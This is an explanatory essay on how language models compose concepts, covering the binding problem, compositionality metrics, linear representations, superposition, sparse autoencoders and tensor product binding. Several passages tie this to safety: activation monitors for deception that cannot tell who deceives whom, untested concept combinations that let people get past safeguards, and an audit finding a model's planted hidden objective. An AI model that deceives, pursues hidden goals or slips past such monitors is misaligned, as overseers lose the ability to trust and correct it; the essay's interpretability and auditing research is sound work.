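# How language models compose concepts, and why it may matter for AI safety

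## What it means for a network to compose concepts

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. It converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, and all its later steps are arithmetic on these lists. When a model processes the sentence "cats chase dogs", the lists have to represent cats, dogs, chasing, and which animal chases which. Composition is the way the representations of parts combine into the representation of a whole. Researchers disagree about what rules govern that combination in current models, whether general rules exist, and whether people who want to make these models safe need to know them.

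### Vectors, the residual stream and neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a starting vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each one. In a large model, each vector has thousands of entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part (the MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Each part takes the vector as input and adds its result to it instead of replacing it. This running vector is called the residual stream. "Activation" and "representation" are general terms for any list of numbers that the network computes while processing an input, including the residual stream.

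Suppose a token's vector starts at [1, 0] and attention adds [0.5, 0.5], so the residual stream holds [1.5, 0.5]. Each neuron in the feed-forward part then computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, using fixed weights. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 gets 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. In the simplest designs, a negative sum is set to zero. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by its result and adds the product to the stream. If the output vector is [0, 1], the neuron adds [0, 2.5] and the stream becomes [1.5, 3]. Real transformers also rescale the stream before attention and the feed-forward part use it, and thousands of neurons act on it at once.

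A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on paper, and much of the research concerns the directions of such arrows. [1, 2] and [2, 4] have the same direction but different lengths. To compare two directions, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two lengths. For [3, 4] and [4, 3], each of length 5, the cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. It is 0 for [3, 4] and [4, −3] (perpendicular) and −1 for [3, 4] and [−3, −4] (opposite).

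Perpendicular directions are useful because changing a vector along one does not change its component along another. But a three-dimensional space has at most three mutually perpendicular directions, such as [1, 2, 2], [2, 1, −2] and [2, −2, 1]. A model that stores more concepts than it has dimensions must therefore let some of their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Here, a concept is something that people name and that an input can be about, such as "dog" or "Spanish". A feature is a unit of information that the network itself represents. The two need not match. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of Spanish, which may correspond to a set of directions that are active in Spanish text, each representing a different aspect of the language.

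### The principle of compositionality and the challenge of 1988

The idea that wholes get their meaning from parts comes from the study of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) opens with the standard statement that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents together determine what the expression means. The principle can also apply outside language, wherever someone can say what the parts are. A no-left-turn sign, for example, combines a red circle, a diagonal bar and a bent arrow, each of which contributes roughly the same meaning to other signs. The principle is harder to apply to a vector such as [2.6, 1.5], because nothing about it shows what its parts are or whether it has any.

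In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn used this difficulty to challenge connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple connected units. Their premise was that human thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might well be able to say only one of these, because one can learn any page of a phrase book without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the natural explanation for systematicity is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, and that each part contributes about the same meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms support this explanation, because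 systematicity fails when words don't contribute their usual meanings. Knowing "kicked" and "bucket", for example, is little help with "the man kicked the bucket".

They argued that networks lack such parts. They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes symbols on a tape, and the string "A&B" physically contains the string "A". The second has a node with the label "A&B" and a connection that excites another node with the label "A". The "A&B" node has no parts, even though its label does, and the machine would run exactly the same if somebody swapped the labels. A network like this can draw the right inference, but nothing in its design explains why a network that handles "A and B" should also handle "B and A".

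Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network can be built to manipulate symbols, but objected that it would then merely implement the older theory. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. They either fail to explain systematicity, or explain it by building a language of thought and so offer no alternative to one. A series of models tried to avoid both outcomes, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged that it had generally been unclear whether they succeeded.

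The dilemma is a problem for someone who wants a rival theory of the human mind. Its second horn is not a problem for someone who wants to know how a particular language model works, and it might be good news, since people could write down the workings of a network that turned out to implement a symbol system. But the dilemma assumes systematicity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn could take as obvious in humans but which has to be tested by experiment in a language model.

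### The binding problem

The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two-number vectors: if "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Suppose "cats" is [1.0, 0.5] and "chase" is [0.3, 1.2]. Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both sum to [3.3, 1.4], because addition ignores order, and the rest of the network can't tell from that vector which sentence it represents. Addition also gives 4 − 7 the same vector as 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" the same vector as "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network ties each element to its position.

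A network could still combine concepts by addition if it had a separate vector for each concept in each role, such as one for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that language models do this, because it requires an independent representation for every combination of word and position. Fifty thousand words in twenty positions would need a million vectors, which is a large number but not large enough to rule this out by itself.

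Fodor and Pylyshyn raised an older and more serious objection, which is that a set of features doesn't record which features belong together. The features John-agent, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, Sally-patient, loving and hating fit the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, but they fit the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary equally well. To separate the two, the features must become more specific (agent-of-loving-Mary, and so on), until the system needs roughly as many primitive features as the language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as seconds in the history of the universe. And if John-agent and John-patient are unrelated primitives, nothing ensures that a system with one also has the other, so systematicity is again unexplained. The main alternative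 is to build the vector for "cats as subject" from a vector for "cats" and a vector for "subject", as the tensor product representation does by multiplying the two.

A transformer does more than add up word vectors. Its attention and feed-forward layers add further vectors that depend on word order and context. The binding problem is therefore an objection to describing the model as a sum of word concepts, and it does not prove that language models confuse cats with dogs. Anyone who defends the additive description has to explain where the model represents information about order.

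### Which concepts, and by what rule

Knowing which concepts a representation contains is different from knowing the rule by which they combine. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a concept from a model's activations. Probes for "cats", "dogs" and "chasing" could score perfectly on both "dogs are chasing cats" and "cats are chasing dogs" without showing who is chasing whom. This matters for safety because a monitor that only checks activations for the concepts "model", "user" and "deceive" would respond the same way when the model registers that a user is deceiving it and when the model plans to deceive the user.

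Answering the second question requires some answer to the first, because a rule must have something to combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a similar point about the debate over connectionism. That debate has mostly been about whether thoughts have meaningful constituents, and whether these contribute the same thing to every thought in which they occur, although people often present it as a debate about compositionality. The question of compositionality arises only if there are constituents.

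### Measuring compositionality

Several researchers have tried to turn "compositional" into a number. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed tree reconstruction error. The evaluator supplies three things: a tree for each input that shows how it breaks into parts, a rule for combining vectors (written ∗), and a measure of distance δ. The method then searches for the set of part vectors which, combined by ∗ along the trees, comes closest to the vectors the network really produced. The error for an input x is

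TRE(x) = δ(f(x), f̂(x)),

where f(x) is the network's own vector and f̂(x) the best reconstruction. Averaging over all inputs gives a score for the whole network, and zero means perfectly compositional under that rule.

Suppose a network represents a blue square as [3, 1], a blue triangle as [3, 5], a green square as [1, 1] and a green triangle as [1, 5]. Adding a color vector to a shape vector reproduces all four exactly, with blue = [3, 0], green = [1, 0], square = [0, 1] and triangle = [0, 5]. If the green triangle were at [2, 4] instead, no choice of color and shape vectors would reproduce all four, and the smallest possible average error would be about 0.35 in Euclidean distance.

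Andreas proves that if every input has its own tree and the evaluator may pick any rule, a rule that lists the right answer for each pair of parts always brings the error to zero. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to a restricted family of rules. But the family can also be too narrow. If it contains only addition, a green square beside a blue triangle gets the same representation as a green triangle beside a blue square, whatever vectors are used for the parts.

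When the measure was applied to two-word English phrases, with addition as the rule, people tended to rate phrases with higher error as less compositional, though the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Application form" and "polo shirt" scored among the most compositional phrases, and "lip service" and "nest egg" among the least. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) later adapted the measure to language models by fitting the rule that best predicts a phrase's vector from the vectors of its two halves.

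The error describes how a representation is built, but it doesn't reliably predict how well a network handles new combinations, which has to be tested separately. Andreas trained 100 pairs of small networks to invent a code for describing two objects, and withheld a third of the possible object pairs during training. Codes with a lower error, meaning more compositional ones, showed a smaller drop in performance from familiar to new pairs. But they also did worse overall, largely because some of them were trivial, such as sending the same message every time. Some codes with a high error generalised well.

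A different line of work tries to do without supplied parts and rules. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, start from Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. They imagine the shortest program that outputs a whole collection of representations Z, and assume that it first writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each one and then translates the sentences W into vectors. Their measure is

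C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W),

the complexity of the representations divided by what remains once the sentences are known. It is high when the representations are rich and the translation from sentences to vectors is simple.

The contrast is between a lookup table and a rule. With a vocabulary of 1,000 symbols and sentences three symbols long, a table that assigns an arbitrary vector to every sentence needs a billion entries. If each symbol has its own vector and the translation concatenates them, 1,000 entries are enough. A representation that never varies also scores low because it expresses nothing, even though its translation is as simple as possible.

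No procedure can compute K exactly, and Elmoznino and colleagues left estimating C(Z) to future work. They did estimate a variant that applies when the sentences are given. By this measure, English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese are about equally compositional, assuming all five are equally expressive.

The newest definition, from Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, measures what joining two parts adds. For each part, and for the whole, they take the model that best compresses it, and ask how much information one needs to get the whole's model from those of the parts:

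C(x_a, x_b → x) = K(m_x | m_a, m_b).

If two program fragments each contain the same block of code once, turning that block into a reusable function is justified only when the fragments are considered together, and that function is new structure. Combining two unrelated programs, or adding a second fragment that only reuses the first one's functions, creates almost no new structure.

Both definitions address a fair complaint about tree reconstruction error, that it measures compositionality only relative to parts the researcher supplies. But nobody can yet compute their general versions for a large language model. Researchers who study such models still do roughly what Andreas did: they propose parts and a rule for combining them, fit them, and measure the remaining error.

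### Why untested combinations matter for safety

Rules of composition matter partly because it is impractical to check every combination of concepts. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a system that has learned from "black dog" and "white cat" should also handle "black cat". They also point to factual questions in many languages, where the number of cases is the number of facts times the number of languages. A developer who wanted to test them all would have to pay for every translation.

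A set of n concepts forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about n²/2. For 10,000 concepts, that is about 50 million pairs. The same concepts form about 167 billion triples and more than 400 trillion combinations of four. At a thousand tests a second, the pairs would take 14 hours, the triples a little over five years and the combinations of four about 13,000 years. Automatic testing could therefore cover every pair, provided that one wording per pair is enough and a machine can judge the answers. The argument that there are too many combinations to test depends on the larger ones, and ordinary requests to a language model involve far more than two concepts.

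Testing a random sample of pairs can miss many failures. If 3,000 randomly chosen pairs all pass, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one pair in a thousand fails. But among fifty million pairs, that still allows for up to 50,000 failures, and a person needs to find only one of them to get around a model's safeguards.

A rule would reduce the number of combinations that need testing, just as it shrinks the lookup table. Given 10,000 concept vectors and a correct account of how the model combines them, one could predict the results of untested combinations, or at least choose which to test first. Lu and colleagues pursue the second, more modest goal, using the angles between concept vectors to pick out combinations likely to fail. But a rule fitted to tested combinations covers untested ones only if the model follows it there too. Just as language has idioms, a model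 may have exceptions to the rule, including in the combinations that matter most.

Researchers disagree about how networks might implement such rules, and whether they do. Some hold the linear representation hypothesis, which says that concepts are directions in activation space and that a model combines them by adding them. Others think a model binds each concept to a role, so that its representation of "cats" differs in a regular way depending on whether the cats are chasing or being chased. Others think concepts are curved shapes in activation space, and that context moves them. Some look for composition in the neurons and circuits that carry out a computation, rather than in the arrangement of the activations. Sceptics suspect that models rely on many narrow, local tricks and follow no general rule. Another group would leave the question open and work on tools that translate a model's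 internals into human words, because they think this is what safety work can use.

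## The view that concepts are directions and combine by addition

The linear representation hypothesis takes addition as the rule of composition: every feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the features present in the input. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as

h = Σ c_i,

where h is the activation and c_i the vector of the i-th concept. It often helps to separate strength from direction and write h = Σ z_i a_i, where a_i is a fixed vector and the number z_i is the strength of feature i in this input. If "tennis" is [1, 0] and "England" is [0.6, 0.8], a report from Wimbledon with tennis at strength 2 and England at strength 1 gets the activation [2.6, 0.8].

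Only this last step has to be linear. A network may need many layers of nonlinear computation to work out that a text is about tennis, and the hypothesis concerns only how it stores the answer. Zhang and McCoy note that much work on the internals of models assumes the hypothesis, often without stating it. The amount of work that relies on the hypothesis therefore doesn't show how much it has been tested.

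### From word analogies to a definition

The idea goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier and simpler networks learned for single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that king − man + woman is close to queen. For example, if man is [1, 0], woman [1, 1], king [3, 0] and queen [3, 1], then woman − man and queen − king both equal [0, 1], and the four words form a parallelogram with a "gender" side and a "royalty" side. Real embeddings fit this pattern less neatly. Mikolov's team excluded the input words from the possible answers, which makes the test easier, and Zhang and McCoy included them when they ran similar tests. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) also note in *The Geometry of Concepts* that several papers found that these four words form a poor parallelogram.

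*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of evidence that language models represent concepts as directions. Differences between paired words point in similar directions, linear probes can read concepts from activations, and adding a vector can steer the output, for instance from a false answer to a true one. A concept could satisfy one of these without the others. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave a definition that connects them.

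They start from the last step of the model, where a vector λ(x) for the text so far meets an output vector γ(y) for each possible next token:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

Pairs of tokens that differ in only one respect, such as king and queen, define a concept W. The concept has a linear representation if the difference for every such pair, for example γ(queen) − γ(king), is a positive multiple of one vector γ̄_W. The logarithm of P(queen)/P(king) is λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is then a positive multiple of λ(x) · γ̄_W, so a probe can use this one dot product to measure how strongly the text favours the female word. Steering uses a matching vector on the text side. Adding it to the vector for "Long live the" should move the model from "king" to "queen" without moving it from English to French.

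Calling gender and language independent directions requires a way to measure angles, and the usual way is arbitrary here. Suppose the gender direction is [1, 0] and the language direction is [1, 1], 45 degrees apart. The map that sends [p, q] to [p − q, q] turns them into [1, 0] and [0, 1], which are perpendicular. If λ(x) is changed to compensate, every probability stays the same. Park and colleagues therefore use a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They estimate it as γ̄ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄′, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The same inner product also converts the probing vector into the steering vector.

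Perpendicularity thus depends partly on how one chooses to measure it, and the stronger evidence comes from the pairs. Park and colleagues found that differences within matched pairs are more parallel to the concept's direction than differences within random pairs are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) extends the point about measurement by treating the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, each with a different standard for when two representations are the same. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the original method works only for two-valued concepts that single-token pairs can express. The method may therefore not work for a concept such as "deceptive".

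### Hierarchies of concepts

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. "King" has the counterpart "queen", but no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) therefore represented such concepts as vectors with a definite length as well as a direction. The vectors for three alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, then form the corners of a triangle, those for four form the corners of a tetrahedron, and so on.

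Park and colleagues' main result concerns how broad concepts relate to more specific ones. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) states the condition that the difference between a child concept and its parent is perpendicular to the parent. If "animal" is [2, 0], then "bird" could be [2, 1] and "mammal" [2, −1]. Only the second number differs among the three, so making a concept more specific doesn't change the broader one. Park and colleagues checked this on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models.

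Two posts on the LessWrong forum, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, dispute what the check shows. They report that the same perpendicular directions and shapes appear practically everywhere, including where there is no hierarchy to represent. This objection is serious because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and any three points not on one line make a triangle. The pattern is therefore informative only if meaningless categories lack it. Even a real trace of hierarchy could have a mundane cause, since *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry to which words appear together in text.

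### How a small space holds many features

There are theoretical reasons to expect concepts to be directions, even where measurements are disputed. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues argue that most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, and that a neuron can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives linear structure from the training objective and the tendencies of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights.

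But a language model seems to need far more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. To see how superposition copes with this, take three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = [1, 0], a₂ = [−0.5, 0.87], a₃ = [−0.5, −0.87].

Each of the three directions has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is [1, 0]. Its dot products with the three directions give readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, and a neuron that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) removes them, leaving the correct answer 1, 0, 0.

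If the first two features are both active, the activation is [0.5, 0.87] and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the ReLU, the right features are on, but at half strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel to [0, 0], and the network can't distinguish this input from one with no active features.

The scheme is therefore useful when features are rarely active together. Suppose each of the three features is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Superposition then fails on the roughly 0.7 per cent of inputs where two or more are active together. A network that gave the first two features perpendicular directions and ignored the third would fail whenever the third was active, or 5 per cent of the time. If each feature were active half the time, both schemes would fail on half of all inputs, and superposition would have no advantage.

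Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. Their network compresses a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and is trained to recover x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a list of adjustable constants. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Superposition never helped without the ReLU.

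They also defined how much of a dimension each feature occupies:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where W_i is the vector of feature i and Ŵ_i is the same vector scaled to length 1. For the three directions above this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions that correspond to regular shapes, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this tidy geometry was partly peculiar to the toy setting, and were more confident that superposition itself occurs in real models. Some later work on neurons holds that researchers misdiagnosed it.

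### How many features fit

In high dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller than in a plane. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. With fifty features active at strength 1, the interference on any one of them is about 0.11 if the overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel, but 0.77 if they all have the same sign.

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics from the early 2000s, studies when one can recover a long list of numbers from a shorter one. Its central result is that if at most k of m features are active, roughly k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover all their strengths exactly. Of all the lists that would produce the observed vector, the decoder picks the one with the smallest total strength. In the three-direction example, if strengths can't be negative and at most two features are active, one can recover the strengths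 exactly by subtracting the lowest reading from all three and dividing by 1.5. The readings 0.5, 0.5 and −1 become 1, 1 and 0.

That guarantee assumes the activation is exactly a sum of features. With noise, the error stays bounded if the directions satisfy a condition from the definition of a dictionary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026). The condition is that, for some γ > 0, every list v with at most 2k active entries satisfies ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖, where A is the matrix of feature directions. This means that two k-sparse lists that are far apart can't produce nearly the same activation. If the noise has length at most ε, any k-sparse list that fits the observation to within ε is at most 2ε/γ away from the true one. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the error is at most 0.04, so strong features are still recovered, but a feature with strength 0.02 could be missed.

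A neuron can't run a search, because it only takes a weighted sum and adjusts the result. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove bounds on the number of dimensions needed if a single weighted sum must be able to read each feature to within a fixed error. For m features with k active at once, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. With a million features and fifty active at once, recovery by search needs about 500 dimensions, while linear reading needs somewhere between 6,300 and 34,500, leaving out constant factors that the theory doesn't fix. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for search and quadruples those needed for linear reading.

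The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. With that many dimensions, all the overlaps between directions are below ε/k, so k active features contribute a total error below ε. For the lower limit, Garg and colleagues use a table of how strongly each reading vector responds to each feature. The values should be near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere, but this isn't possible with too few dimensions. Some reading vector must then respond to at least 2k wrong features, and k of these shift its output the same way. Adding a ReLU and a constant, as a neuron does, doesn't help much.

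For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues observe that if each feature keeps the same chance of being active, adding features also raises k, the number active at once. The total number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

Garg and colleagues also distinguish the vector that represents a feature from the vector used to read it, which people often treat as the same. Suppose a model represents "cat" as [1, 0] and "happy" as [0.6, 0.8]. These vectors overlap heavily, but [1, −0.75] can be used to read "cat" without interference from "happy", because its dot product is 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy". So a safety team that finds a good probe for deception may not have found the right vector to add or remove.

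### Composition and superposition as rivals

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that superposition competes with composition for the same space. His example, from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, has four shapes in four colors, and neurons that are either on or off. A network could give each of the sixteen colored shapes its own neuron. It could use eight neurons, four for colors and four for shapes, and turn on one of each. Or it could use four neurons and assign each colored shape an arbitrary pattern, since four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns.

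The eight-neuron code is compositional. A later neuron that responds to green things needs only one connection, and it also works for green shapes that were not in the training data. The four-neuron code, which is pure superposition, is the most compact, but no single weighted sum can pick out most colors or shapes, and the pattern for a green square can't be worked out from the patterns for a red square and a green circle.

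A group of m on-off neurons has 2^m possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so the neurons can represent at most m features. If features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, and up to 2^m of them fit. Real features fall in between, since most texts involve few of them and many combinations never occur. Olah argues that a network can use the patterns that those missing combinations would have needed to store other features. Superposition in a language model therefore relies on certain concepts not occurring together, and it is most likely to fail when a text combines concepts in an unusual way.

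The sixteen-neuron code, unlike the compositional one, can represent a red circle together with a blue square without confusing them with a blue circle and a red square. It also shows a weakness of probes, because a probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the four red neurons, even though Olah would not count "red" as one of the network's features.

### A complete list of features

Elhage and colleagues argued that if an activation is a sum of features, and researchers could list every feature, they could make safety claims about everything the model represents, including dangers that nobody had thought to look for. They expected the list to include a feature for deception, since a model that understands people has to represent it. They therefore hoped for a subtler claim, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain computations. They added that the list would have to hold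 beyond a narrow range of inputs, because a safety claim has to cover unfamiliar inputs too.

Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt to produce such a list. Training one begins with a large collection of activations from the model. An encoder turns each activation h into a long list of strengths, f = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b))), where TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. A decoder multiplies each surviving strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to give a reconstruction ĥ. Gradient descent then adjusts both parts to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖². Other versions drop the fixed k and add a penalty for each active feature, so that the loss is

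L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where ‖f‖₀ counts the nonzero strengths and λ sets the price of each. On activations from the three-direction example, a dictionary with three entries and k = 1 could reproduce every input with one active feature, and its entries would be the three original directions. Nobody labels anything during training. Researchers find out what a feature means afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

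Li and colleagues studied the arrangement of such features in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. They first looked for parallelograms like the one for king and queen, and found mostly noise. One reason was interference from irrelevant properties such as word length, which was the largest source of variation in the model's early activations and distorted the comparison of Austria and Vienna with Switzerland and Bern. After they projected out such properties, the parallelograms became much clearer. But the projection method keeps the directions in which known groups of word pairs differ most from each other relative to the variation within each group, so some of the improvement is built in. The result is therefore better evidence that other variation can obscure parallelograms than of how common parallelograms are.

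The evidence for clusters is firmer. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through the model and grouped about 16,000 features by how often they were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens. The grouping didn't use the features' directions, yet features that were active together tended to point in similar directions, far more than expected by chance. Features for mathematics and code, for instance, formed a region of their own. The features as a whole also spread out much more along some directions than others, most markedly in the middle layers. These findings don't fit the toy models, which had suggested that features are spaced as far apart as possible.

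### Unstable dictionaries

A list of features is of little use if repeating the method gives a different list. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that only a fraction of features recur when a sparse autoencoder is retrained from a different random start (cited in Shani 2026, *From Found to Designed*). Larger dictionaries also tend to split a general feature into several narrow ones, which raises the suspicion that the features are products of the method.

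Peng and colleagues answer with a theory in which the true features exist but a dictionary of limited size can recover only some of them. They prove that if an activation is exactly a sparse sum of features, and the features occur in enough combinations, the true dictionary is essentially the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that is also exact must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. They also prove that, with the right sparsity, larger dictionaries recover more of the features, starting with the most common.

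This account also explains splitting. Suppose the true features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for one feature learns a blend that is active for all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn all the true features. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in dictionaries for an embedding model from Google. In a dictionary of 512 features, the feature for words beginning with "a" was active for 96 per cent of words beginning with "ab". This fell to 24 per cent at 2,048 features and rose to 95 per cent at 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at once.

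Across two embedding models, about 70 per cent of the directions in a 4,096-entry dictionary had a close match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries from different training data shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions, while a standard method that ignores sparsity never exceeded 15 per cent. The theory may also explain some of the clusters that Li and colleagues found, because neighbouring features could be combinations that share a component. Among features for two-letter beginnings, the typical cosine similarity fell from 0.144 to 0.008 as the dictionary grew from about 32,000 to 131,000 entries.

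This is the best answer so far to the objection that the features are arbitrary, but it gives less reason to expect a complete list of them. Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which turn whole texts into single vectors for search and comparison, and they leave the residual stream of a text-generating model as a next step. Matching a small dictionary's features to 131,072 candidates is also easier than the reverse, so many entries in the largest dictionaries could still be unstable. The theory guarantees the recovery of only common features. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the guarantee for a dictionary of 131,072 covers only about 360 features, up to a constant factor, although simulations did much better. A feature for a dangerous behavior that a model almost never shows would be among the last to be recovered.

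### Disappointing results and features that don't add up

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers using sparse autoencoder features were worse than simple linear probes on the raw activations at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, when the kinds of prompts were absent from training. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result counts against sparse autoencoders more than against the linear hypothesis, since linear probes also read a concept from a direction. Peng and others argued the same year that sparse autoencoders should be used to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. Li and colleagues mention an experiment that supports this view, in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and one team of auditors found it quickly by looking at sparse autoencoder features.

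*Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reports a finding that is more troubling for composition. A method can find directions that look meaningful one at a time and still miss the parts that the model adds together. The researchers tested whether the vectors for two concepts add up to the vector for their combination. They made the vector for a labelled concept, such as "red", by averaging a model's activations over all examples of it. In simple computer-generated images, the color and shape vectors were roughly perpendicular, and scores for "red" and "sphere" predicted "red sphere" perfectly. On photographs of birds, labelled concepts scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, concepts that dictionary learning found without labels scored 0.65, and random vectors scored 0.45. With another unsupervised method, adding "white birds" to "small birds"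 did not give "small white birds", even though each direction picked out the right birds by itself.

### Order and structure

The formula h = Σ c_i has no term for order, so the binding problem applies to it. Zhang and McCoy give the example of a small network that learns to reverse sequences of numbers. The network would fail if 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 had the same activation.

A defender can reply that the features are "2 in first place", "1 in second place" and so on, which takes only 120 vectors for twenty numbers and six positions. Elhage and colleagues allow for this, noting that whether a representation is linear depends on which features one chooses. But separate vectors don't explain systematicity, as Fodor and Pylyshyn objected, and the formula becomes hard to refute, because a defender can explain almost any failure of addition by positing a new feature. Curved arrangements, such as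 a circle for the days of the week, raise a similar question about what counts as one feature.

Some of the features needed to make the formula work may have no meaning of their own. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses "ID vectors", which a network may use to mark two pieces of information as belonging to the same thing. These vectors don't correspond to anything in the input or output. If a complete list of features included them, an auditor could read every item and still not know who is deceiving whom.

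## The view that concepts are bound to roles

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to represent structures, such as sentences, as numbers. He described a structure as a set of fillers (the words of a sentence, for example), each in a role such as subject or object. Each filler and each role has one vector, and multiplying the two gives the representation of that filler in that role, so a word doesn't need a separate, unrelated vector for every role. Smolensky proposed this tensor product representation as a way networks could represent symbols. Its current advocates, including Smolensky, hold that language models learn something close to it on their own.

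### Binding by multiplication

The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table of all the products of one entry of f with one entry of r. It has a row for each entry of f and a column for each entry of r. The representation of a whole structure is the sum of the tables for its filler-role pairs:

Σ f_i ⊗ r_i.

In a small example that leaves out the verb, let cats = [1, 0], dogs = [0, 1], subject = [1, 0] and object = [0, 1]. For "cats chase dogs", cats ⊗ subject has the rows [1, 0] and [0, 0], and dogs ⊗ object has the rows [0, 0] and [0, 1]. Their sum has the rows [1, 0] and [0, 1]. For "dogs chase cats", the sum of dogs ⊗ subject and cats ⊗ object has the rows [0, 1] and [1, 0]. The two sentences get different tables, although they contain the same words and roles.

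To find the subject, we take the dot product of each row of the table with the subject vector, [1, 0]. For "cats chase dogs" the result is [1, 0], the vector for cats. For "dogs chase cats" it is [0, 1], the vector for dogs. Researchers call this step unbinding.

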